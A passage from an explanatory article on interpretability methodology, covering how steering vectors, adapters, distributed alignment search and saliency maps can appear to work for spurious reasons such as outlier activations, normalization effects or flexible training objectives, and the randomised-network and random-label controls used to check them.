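# How to tell whether a learned intervention on a neural network reflects its target

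## What learned interventions are and how they can work for the wrong reason

A learned intervention is a change, computed from data, that researchers make inside a trained neural network to alter its behaviour. In a language model, it may be a vector added to the model's internal state, a small set of extra weights, or the replacement of part of the internal state with content from another input. Researchers use such interventions to control models, for example to make a chatbot more truthful without retraining it, and to gather evidence about what models represent. If adding a "truthfulness" vector makes a model answer more truthfully, researchers may conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the model represents truthfulness along that direction.

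A change in behaviour is not enough to support that conclusion. The output may have changed because the intervention engaged the intended concept, or because it disturbed something in the network that almost any intervention of the same size, or with the same training, would have disturbed. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) lists several rival explanations for a successful steering experiment, including a direction that is broadly disruptive and an artifact of how the vector was constructed. To tell the explanations apart, experimenters run controls, which repeat the procedure with one ingredient removed, such as the concept, the labels or the network's trained weights.

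### The residual stream and steering vectors

A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of a few thousand numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. The numbers in it are called activations, and researchers also use "activation" for the whole vector at a given layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating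 each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

Since everything the model computes about a token passes through this vector, editing the vector changes the output. A steering vector is a fixed vector that the experimenter adds to it. The commonest recipe is the difference in means. The experimenter runs the model on a set $P$ of texts that show the concept and a set $N$ of texts that do not, records the activation $h$ at one layer for each text, and subtracts one average from the other:

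$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} h_j$$

On a new prompt, the experimenter adds a multiple of this vector at the same layer and lets the rest of the computation run as usual:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) built vectors this way for concepts such as joy and evil. For each concept, it compared 500 responses from a model instructed to express the concept with 500 that either expressed the opposite concept or came from an empty prompt. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used a variant with matched pairs. Each pair consists of one question with two opposed answers, such as one that flatters the user and one that does not, and the vector is the average difference within pairs.

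Computing the difference in means doesn't use the model's output. Other methods use the output to adjust an arbitrary starting vector step by step until the model produces the wanted responses. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is similar, since it trains a direction or subspace so that swapping its contents between two inputs swaps the model's output.

### Adapters and attribution maps

An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay frozen. The best-known kind is the low-rank update, or LoRA. It replaces a layer's weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of $B$), $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. An adapter is more flexible than a steering vector, which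 makes the same addition whatever the prompt, because the adapter's contribution, $BAx$, depends on the input $x$.

An attribution map gives each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, a score meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. Many maps start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one input value changed slightly. Some multiply the gradient by the input value. Unlike steering vectors and adapters, attribution maps don't change how the network runs, but they raise the same doubt. A map can look sensible because it reflects what the network learned, or because it follows the structure of the input and the architecture, which would be there without any learning.

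### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The coordinates of the residual stream differ enormously in size. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B the median magnitude was about 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. They proposed calling a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly a thousand times the median. LLaMA2-7B has at most four of these among some 40,000 numbers, always in the same two coordinates and only on the starting token and the first full stop or line break. In Mixtral-8x7B, the largest magnitude was 7,100 and the median was 0.3. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536 and overflowed a common 16-bit number format.

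These few values carry almost no information about the text, but the network depends heavily on them. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting the activations to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94 per cent. They work like constants that later layers rely on, and one of their effects is to direct attention (the mechanism by which one token's computation takes in information from others) towards the tokens that carry them. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced the appearance of massive activations to a single coordinate in the input to one layer's feed-forward block. When that coordinate is extreme enough, the block outputs massive activations.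 The paper did not study steering, but its result implies that an intervention earlier in the network could accidentally switch these constants on or off.

An outlier dimension, which is easy to confuse with a massive activation, is a coordinate whose values are far larger than the rest on most inputs, whatever the token. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran eight models on 50,000 fragments of text. They counted a last-layer coordinate as an outlier when its median magnitude fell within the top 1 per cent of all magnitudes in that layer, and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions per model, out of 3,584 to 5,120 coordinates. Sun and colleagues, using an older definition of outliers, found no overlap between outlier dimensions and massive activations in two LLaMA2 models.

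Macocco and colleagues also found out what many of these coordinates do. In the model pythia-12b, they set every last-layer coordinate to zero except the 36 outliers. The model normally predicted 7,504 different tokens across the 50,000 fragments. It now predicted only 195, and on 15,272 fragments its prediction was "the". When they instead zeroed only the outliers, accuracy dropped from 43.0 to 34.3 per cent and the number of different tokens predicted rose to 11,116. Zeroing 36 random coordinates made practically no difference. The outliers supply a near-constant push towards frequent words, which the remaining coordinates have to counteract whenever a rarer word fits. Five of the eight models behaved like this. In the other three, the outliers either had little effect on accuracy or showed no clear link to common words.

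A steering vector with a large component along such coordinates can therefore make common words in general more or less likely. If the behaviour under study shows up as a rare word, a vector that only makes "the" and "a" less likely would raise that word's probability, along with the probability of thousands of others.

Sampling error alone can put a large coordinate into a steering vector. Across 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, while a coordinate of median size had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If two groups of 100 texts do not differ systematically, the typical chance difference between their means in a coordinate is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/100}$, or about 20 for the massive coordinate and 0.04 for the ordinary one. Because 4,096 chance differences of 0.04 combine to a length of only 2.7, the resulting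 "steering vector" would point almost entirely along the massive coordinate, with no concept behind it. This happens only if the averages include the token that carries the massive activation, and many experimenters avoid that by reading activations at the last token of the prompt. Outlier dimensions are harder to avoid because they are large on most tokens. A single coordinate has dominated a published steering vector for a Gemma model.

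### Why directions of equal length differ in effect

Even apart from a few extreme coordinates, activations vary much more along some directions than others. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) measured this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, very few directions accounted for 90 to 95 per cent of all variation. This concentration coincided with outliers. The largest activation in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B was around 8,000, while in Llama-3-8B the largest was 30 to 40 and the variation was spread over more directions.

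The output is also more sensitive to some directions than to others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of equal length to the residual stream of GPT-2 small and measured the change in next-token probabilities by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. On average, random vectors with no preferred direction changed the output less than random vectors drawn to match the spread and correlations of real activations. A plausible reason is that later layers learned to rely mainly on the directions in which activations normally vary. They also report that the pattern was less clear on individual tokens than in the average.

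Luo and colleagues put the same point in a formula. For a small push of length $c$ along a unit vector $v$,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of the same length $c$ can have very different values of $v^\top F v$. If the values differ by a factor of 100, the less potent vector has to be ten times longer to disturb the output equally. Equal length is therefore not equal dose.

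This creates a bias in favour of anything computed from real activations. If activations have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the difference between the means of two random groups of $n$ texts is a random vector with covariance $2\Sigma/n$. Most of its length therefore lies along the directions in which activations vary most. If the output also responds most to those directions, as Lee and Heimersheim's averages suggest for GPT-2 small, this meaningless difference will change the output more than a vector of the same length in a uniformly random direction.

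### Normalization

Before a layer reads the residual stream, the transformer rescales a copy of it. The usual operation in recent models is RMS normalization, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2 + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. An older version, LayerNorm, does the same after subtracting the mean of the coordinates. Without the learned weights, the result has length $\sqrt{d}$ regardless of the input's length. Anything an intervention adds to the stream must therefore share this fixed length with what was already there.

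Suppose the activation $h$ has length $r$ and the experimenter adds a vector $v$ of length $c$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras the sum has length $\sqrt{r^2 + c^2}$. Without the addition, normalization turns $h$ into $\sqrt{d}\,h/r$. With it, the part of the result that comes from $h$ is $\sqrt{d}\,h/\sqrt{r^2+c^2}$. The original content has shrunk by the factor

$$s = \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + c^2}}$$

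This is 0.71 when $c$ equals $r$ and 0.32 when $c$ is three times $r$. The formula depends only on the two lengths, so the result is the same whether the vector represents honesty, French or no concept.

The effect on the output probabilities is simplest when the experimenter adds $v$ just before the final normalization and $v$ itself favours no token. Every logit is then multiplied by $s$, which preserves the ranking of the tokens but narrows the gaps between their logits, so the probabilities move closer together. This is equivalent to raising the temperature of the softmax to $1/s$. The table shows this effect for a question with two possible answers whose logits start 4 apart.

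| Length of added vector, relative to the activation | Factor on original content | Equivalent temperature | Probability of favoured answer | Probability of other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.27 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 78.0% | 22.0% |

An experimenter trying to promote the unlikely answer, and measuring only its probability, would record a twelvefold increase in the last row and could mistake it for success. Uniform shrinkage brings two answers closer to equal probability but cannot reverse their order, so in this simple case a reversal needs some other cause.

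Trained networks appear to use this mechanism themselves. Stolfo and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in models of up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write into directions that the unembedding nearly ignores, so they increase the norm of the residual stream while adding almost nothing to any particular logit. The final normalization then scales all the logits down, which makes the model less confident but hardly changes the order of its predictions. A steering vector that lies partly in those directions would have the same effect.

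Unlike in the simple case, a learned vector need not be at right angles to the activation. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the factor becomes $r/\sqrt{r^2 + c^2 + 2rc\cos\theta}$, which can exceed 1 when the vector points against the activation. The right-angle formula is still a good approximation for random vectors, because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. Most experimenters also steer in a middle layer, where the effect is harder to follow because every later layer starts from a shrunken original signal, and what it computes from that signal is no longer a simple rescaling. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that each component of a model affects almost every component after it through the normalization scale.

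Most vectors favour some tokens. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength grows without limit, the logits converge to those of the normalized steering vector alone, so the prompt no longer affects them. In their experiments at very high strength, the most likely next tokens under the "joy" vector included "happiness" and "laughter". Every vector eventually drowns out the prompt in this way, but the words that replace its content depend on the vector. A measure of success has to detect those vector-specific words without counting the loss of the prompt's content as success.

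Raw steering strengths do not show how strong a typical intervention is on this scale, because activations differ in length between models and layers. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found that their difference-in-means vectors were between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the activations across models of the Qwen3 family. A strength of 5 would mean a $c$ of $0.6r$ in one model and $1.35r$ in another, with shrinkage factors of 0.86 and 0.60. Raj therefore reports the ratio of the two lengths next to the raw strength.

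Even this ratio can be misleading if the average activation length includes tokens with massive activations. As a rough illustration, a vector with 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2 has length 12.8, while a vector with a single coordinate of 2,622 has length at least 2,622. In a text of 100 tokens, one such token raises the average length from 12.8 to about 39. A vector scaled to match this average would be about three times as long as the activation of an ordinary token, as in the last row of the table.

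Two interventions can carry the same amount of a concept and still differ in fluency, because the length of an activation also has an effect separate from meaning. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Classifiers given only the direction of the activation did about as well as those given the whole activation, while those given only its length did little better than chance. When they steered strongly towards a concept and held the direction constant, letting the activation grow somewhat longer reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) by up to a factor of 1.8.

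### Training objectives that can reach almost any output

The three properties above belong to the network. A fourth source of false success lies in the way researchers train an intervention. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, include a steering vector $w$ trained directly on the output. Training looks for the $w$ that maximises

$$\sum_{t} \log P\left(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x;\; h \leftarrow h + w\right)$$

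where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is an example response that shows the concept. This quantity rises whenever the wanted tokens become more probable, by whatever route. The network's own representation of the concept does not appear in it. If the search finds a shortcut through an outlier dimension or the normalization scale, the score improves just the same.

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) describes an extreme test of what such a search can achieve. The experimenters froze Llama-3.1-8B and trained one input vector until the model, given that vector, reproduced a chosen text. This worked for texts of up to 1,568 tokens, and for nearly 800 tokens of random words, which the model could not have learned beforehand. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) used two trained vectors to get hundreds of accurate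 tokens from frozen models in a single pass. It also found that different vectors can produce the same text. The vectors that training happens to find are therefore weak evidence of how the model normally produces that text.

Both experiments fitted a vector to one text at a time. A steering vector is more constrained because it has to work across many prompts, and testing it on prompts outside the training set constrains it further. An adapter has more adjustable parameters and can respond differently to each input, so these requirements constrain it less. Experiments are needed to determine how much freedom remains in a given setting.

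### Five controls

Each of the five controls below changes one thing about the original procedure and keeps the rest.

A norm-matched random direction is a random vector scaled to the length of the learned one and added in the same place. It tests whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. Such a vector is nearly perpendicular to the learned one and often disturbs the output less, so outperforming it is only weak evidence for the learned intervention. Random vectors can also change behaviour. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports one that shifted the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering, which is a reason to draw many.

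A covariance-matched baseline replaces the plain random vector with one that has the spread and correlations of real activations. Lee and Heimersheim generate two artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones and use their difference as the direction. This tests whether a push along directions the network ordinarily uses would be enough to produce the effect, with no concept involved.

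The random-target control repeats the entire training procedure with arbitrary labels or rewards in place of the real ones. It tests whether the method would have reported success even with nothing to find. This control most directly addresses the freedom that the training objective allows. Li and Subramani apply the idea to classifiers that read grammatical features from activations. They give each word form a random class, train an identical classifier on those classes, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task to get the selectivity.

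A cross-target control tests whether an effect is specific to its target or common to learned interventions in general. The experimenter takes an intervention learned for one target and measures its effect on another, or compares interventions learned for different targets. The result is not obvious in advance because different values can yield similar steering vectors, as *VIAS* (2026) notes.

A randomised network has the same architecture as the original, but random weights instead of trained ones. Running the method on it shows whether the result depends on anything the network learned. If an attribution map looks the same on both networks, its appearance does not depend on the learned weights.

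## Attribution maps tested on randomised networks

Randomised networks became a standard control through research on image classifiers. By 2018, attribution maps, or saliency maps, were popular in that field, and researchers judged them largely by eye. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlighted the bird, it seemed to explain the classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that such maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no neural network, so a map can outline the right object and still contain no information about the classifier.

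### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. The weight-randomisation test starts with a trained network and its map for one image. The experimenter replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, recomputes the map for the same image, and measures how similar the two maps are. The experimenter then randomises the next layer down as well, compares the maps again, and continues until no trained weights remain. In Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, this took 17 steps. The team also randomised single layers with the others left trained, and repeated the tests on small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and items of clothing.

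In the label-shuffling test, the experimenter randomly assigns the training labels to the images and trains a new network of the same architecture on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until accuracy on the training images exceeded 95 per cent. The networks could only have memorised those labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, the map cannot explain the relationship between images and labels.

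They measured the similarity between maps in four ways. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, using the means, variances and covariance of the scores. The fourth measure compares histograms of gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of edges in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared gradient maps with pure noise, and all four gave values within 0.002 of zero.

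| Method | How it scores the input | Result of randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate at which the class score changes with each pixel | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Sum of the last convolutional layer's feature maps, weighted by their average gradients | Map changed |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel value | Signs scrambled, outline of the object still visible |
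| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged between a blank image and the real one, then multiplied by the difference between them | Signs scrambled, outline still visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient with negative values set to zero at each step back through the network | Map hardly changed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Map hardly changed |

Whether integrated gradients and gradient × input passed depended on the similarity measure. Their signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while absolute-value rank correlation, SSIM and HOG similarity stayed high. Grad-CAM counted as passing, although by SSIM its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

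Shuffling the labels gave similar results. The maps from the gradient, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad (which averages maps over noisy copies of the image) changed considerably. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly this time, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In a medical example, the team applied guided backpropagation to a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays, and then to the same architecture with entirely random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor could not have used them to check what the network had learned.

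### Why a map can look right without any learning

The shapes in a gradient × input map come from the input. The score of pixel $i$ is $x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is its brightness and $g_i$ is the gradient. The background of an MNIST digit has brightness zero, so its score is zero whatever the network computes, and only the digit can appear in the map. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors instead of gradients. The shapes were still visible. Multiplying by the input also explains why the measures disagreed. Random gradients have random signs, which destroys the signed correlation, but the factor $|x_i|$ is the same in both maps and keeps the absolute values in a similar order.

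Edges can also come from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional filter, a 3 × 3 grid of weights $w$ that slides across the image. The network sets negative responses to zero (an operation called ReLU) and adds up the rest. Away from the border, the gradient of its output $\ell$ at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{\delta} a_{p+\delta}\, w_\delta$$

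where $\delta$ runs over the nine cells of the filter, counted as steps from its centre, and $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area all nine values of $a$ are equal, so every pixel gets the same gradient, which is either the sum of the weights or zero. At an edge some are 1 and others 0, and the gradient takes a different value. The edge therefore shows up for practically any choice of $w$, including a random one.

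In deep networks with random weights, the ordinary gradient loses this structure and resembles noise, while guided backpropagation keeps it. Adebayo and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, which found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image even when the weights are random.

### Dependence on the task

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objected that the choice of images could have produced these results. A typical MNIST or ImageNet picture contains one centred object, which determines the label. The correct map for a trained network highlights that object. A random network may respond to the same object because nothing else is in the picture. The two maps then agree even if the method describes both networks accurately.

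In causal terms the task is a confounder, since it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter tests. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the difference between maps over several tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map for image $x$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The original test is the special case where the only task $t$ is ordinary classification.

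They then designed tasks in which images contained objects that did not determine the answer. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, each image combined a picture from one group of ImageNet classes, such as espresso, with a picture from another group, such as baboon, and only the first group determined the label. The trained network was about 77 per cent accurate. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the relevant picture, while the maps of a random network highlighted both.

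These are example maps, without similarity scores over a whole test set, but they refute the general claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. For ordinary photographs, however, the method's maps for trained and random networks do look alike, so a user cannot tell from a map which kind of network produced it.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that results also vary with how the experimenter draws the random weights. But like Adebayo and colleagues, they found that every method they tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified was sensitive to randomisation.

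### Noise and surviving signal

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between randomisation tests and a test that blurs parts of the image. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the regions that each map scored highest and recorded how far the network's prediction fell. A good map should locate the regions where blurring lowers the prediction most. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on this test than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse under randomisation. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit, also did clearly better than those three methods on the blurring test.

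They traced part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and so, nearly, is the factor. A "method" that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient maps an undeserved advantage.

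The order of randomisation also helps explain why a map may change little. When the experimenter starts at the output, the early layers keep their trained weights until the last steps. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can, so an accurate map gives the lake a low score both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong early activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved a bound on the probability that a group of weak activations outweighs a group of strong ones after passing through random weights. For groups of equal size whose activations differ at least tenfold, the bound is about 3 per cent. Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, add to the effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with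 the original scores, so an accurate map should hardly have changed.

This argument applies only while some trained layers remain. Adebayo and colleagues went on to randomise every weight, and guided backpropagation still drew nearly the same picture. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the blurring test has weaknesses too, because blurred patches make an image unlike those the network was trained on. Five of the six authors had helped to develop LRP, one of the methods that benefit from the reassessment. Binder and colleagues draw the moderate conclusion that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights, but that a larger change in the map does not make one method better than another.

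### Revised tests and current use

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") averages the maps over about 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, so that noise earns less credit. It also randomises from the input upwards, which removes the early signal first. Efficient MPRT compares only the original network with a fully random one, and replaces similarity with a change in complexity:

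$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map for the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of the histogram of scores, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over their range. If a map depends on the network's weights, randomising them should raise the map's entropy.

Efficient MPRT ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient methods, reversing the 2018 order. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so all ten passed the yes-or-no version of the test. The revised tests still did not always rank random maps last, and Efficient MPRT scored only 0.55 to 0.74 on a reliability scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original test. Two of the authors also worked on the paper by Binder and colleagues, so this is more a continuation of that criticism than an independent check of it.

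Recent papers use the test more cautiously. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised layers from the output down, from the input up, and one at a time. Randomising only the first layer left a correlation of 0.11 with the original map, while randomising only the fourth left 0.92. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. The result for its own method, SplitLRP, still depends heavily on the similarity measure. With the last three layers of a network randomised, rank correlation was about 1.00 and HOG similarity 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56.

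*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attribution results, calls both 2018 tests necessary but insufficient. Researchers now broadly agree that a map that does not change under randomisation cannot explain what a network learned, but they still have no accepted way to rank methods by how much their maps change. The comparison between trained and randomised networks has spread well beyond images, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes randomised networks as a general null hypothesis for interpretability research.

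### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Randomising the weights cannot expose every misleading map, because training itself creates some artifacts. The best-studied example comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, treat each patch as a token, and add a class token that collects information about the whole image. A common attribution map for these models shows how strongly the class token attends to each patch in the last layer.

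In DINO, a model trained on images without labels, these maps outline objects well. An algorithm called LOST uses DINO's internal features to find objects without human annotation. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues noticed in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that LOST worked poorly with the successor model, DINOv2, even though DINOv2 was better at other tasks. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots in empty background. Attention weights sum to one, so a few patches with very large weights leave little for the rest, and the object looks faint in the map.

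The bright spots in DINOv2 were tokens whose vectors were roughly ten times as long as those of other tokens. In the largest model, 2.37 per cent of tokens exceeded the length cutoff. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. They occurred in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain sky or wall.

To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a token's position in the image 41.7 per cent of the time for normal tokens, but only 22.8 per cent for high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens held more information about the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft types, a classifier identified the type correctly 79.1 per cent of the time from one high-norm token, compared with 17.1 per cent from one normal token. They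 concluded that the model learns to recognise uninformative patches and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. A bright spot on the sky therefore does not show that the model used the sky as evidence for its answer.

To fix this, they added a few trainable tokens, called registers, which correspond to no part of the image and which the model discards at the end. In models trained with registers, the high-norm patches disappeared. One register was enough to clean the maps, but the team used four. With DINOv2, the share of images in which LOST found an object rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on a standard dataset, and ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3 to 84.8 per cent. With OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the high-norm patches also disappeared, but LOST's score fell from 38.8 to 37.1 per cent.

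### What causes the high norms and what registers leave behind

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found the immediate source of the high-norm patches. In an OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer had consistently large activations on those patches. When the researchers moved these activations to another patch, the high norm and the attention moved with them. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect, so the result depended on which neurons were chosen. Moving the activations into an extra, untrained token cleaned the attention maps without retraining, but setting them to zero reduced ImageNet accuracy by about 20 per cent. The network depends on having these values somewhere, much as language models depend on the massive activations that Sun and colleagues removed.

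In a replication, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that registers clean the maps of DINOv2, but narrowed several other claims. High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, and the base-size OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. In DINOv2-L, some bright spots in the attention map had no unusual norm. In DINOv2-S, which has no distinct high-norm group, the top 2 per cent of tokens by norm predicted the image's class hardly better than the others (57.0 against 55.6 per cent). In the largest DINOv2, the figures were 68.3 and 50.0 per cent. Having one of the highest norms in a model is therefore not enough to make a token store global information. The replication leaves the underlying cause open.

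Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the high norms are a symptom. They scored each patch by the similarity of its final vector to the class token, and measured how often the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box around the labelled object. The rate was 42.7 per cent for a standard vision transformer and 41.5 per cent with registers added. It was 45.3 per cent for the original DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, and 71.1 per cent for a convolutional network trained by the same method. Hiding the highest-scoring half of the patches in the input image did not reduce accuracy, so the network largely did not need the regions that scored highest.

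Their explanation, "lazy aggregation", is that training rewards only the label for the whole image, and attention lets information about the object spread into the more numerous background patches. When they restricted attention to small windows in every layer, the highest-scoring patch fell on the object 59.8 per cent of the time, up from 50.1, but classification accuracy dropped from 72.3 to 63.9 per cent. This supports a role for long-range attention, although a change that reduces accuracy this much may also alter the maps for other reasons.

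Other work suggests that registers relocate the behaviour. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) used interventions to separate two kinds of attention sink, the tokens that absorb a large share of attention. One kind contributes almost nothing and absorbs attention when a layer has nothing to add, and zeroing its contribution made little difference. The other kind sends a shared update to all patches, and zeroing it substantially altered the final representations. Registers took over most of the sinks in DINOv2, but both kinds persisted among the registers. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), citing the experience with DINOv3, suggests that registers may also be insufficient in larger models.

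Cleaning an attention map may therefore change the map much more than the model's behaviour. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) tested this in models that answer questions about images. In models with full attention, removing a sink among the image tokens moved its attention to a text token instead of the relevant object, and the answers stayed nearly the same.

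## Interventions trained on arbitrary labels

When researchers train an intervention on a network, a good score can come from that training rather than from what the network had already learned. The random-target control tests for this by repeating the training with arbitrary labels. Researchers first used it in 2019, on classifiers that predict grammatical properties from a model's activations. In 2024, it overturned a ranking of intervention methods that had put distributed alignment search (DAS) far ahead.

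### How DAS works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, designed DAS to test whether a network computes a particular intermediate quantity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The experimenter runs the network on a base input, such as "The author near the senators", and a source input, such as "The authors near the senators". A good language model continues the first with "is" and the second with "are". If one direction in the activation encodes the subject's grammatical number, copying the source's value along that direction into the base run should make the model continue the base sentence with "are".

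The simplest version uses a single direction. Let $h_b$ and $h_s$ be the activations for the base and source inputs at the same layer, and let $a$ be a vector of length 1. The intervention is

$$h_b \leftarrow h_b + \left(a^\top h_s - a^\top h_b\right) a$$

The number $a^\top h$ is the component of $h$ along $a$. The formula replaces the base's component with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to $a$ unchanged. If the base has a component of −1 and the source has 3, the intervention adds $4a$. The size and sign of the addition depend on the base and source, unlike with a steering vector.

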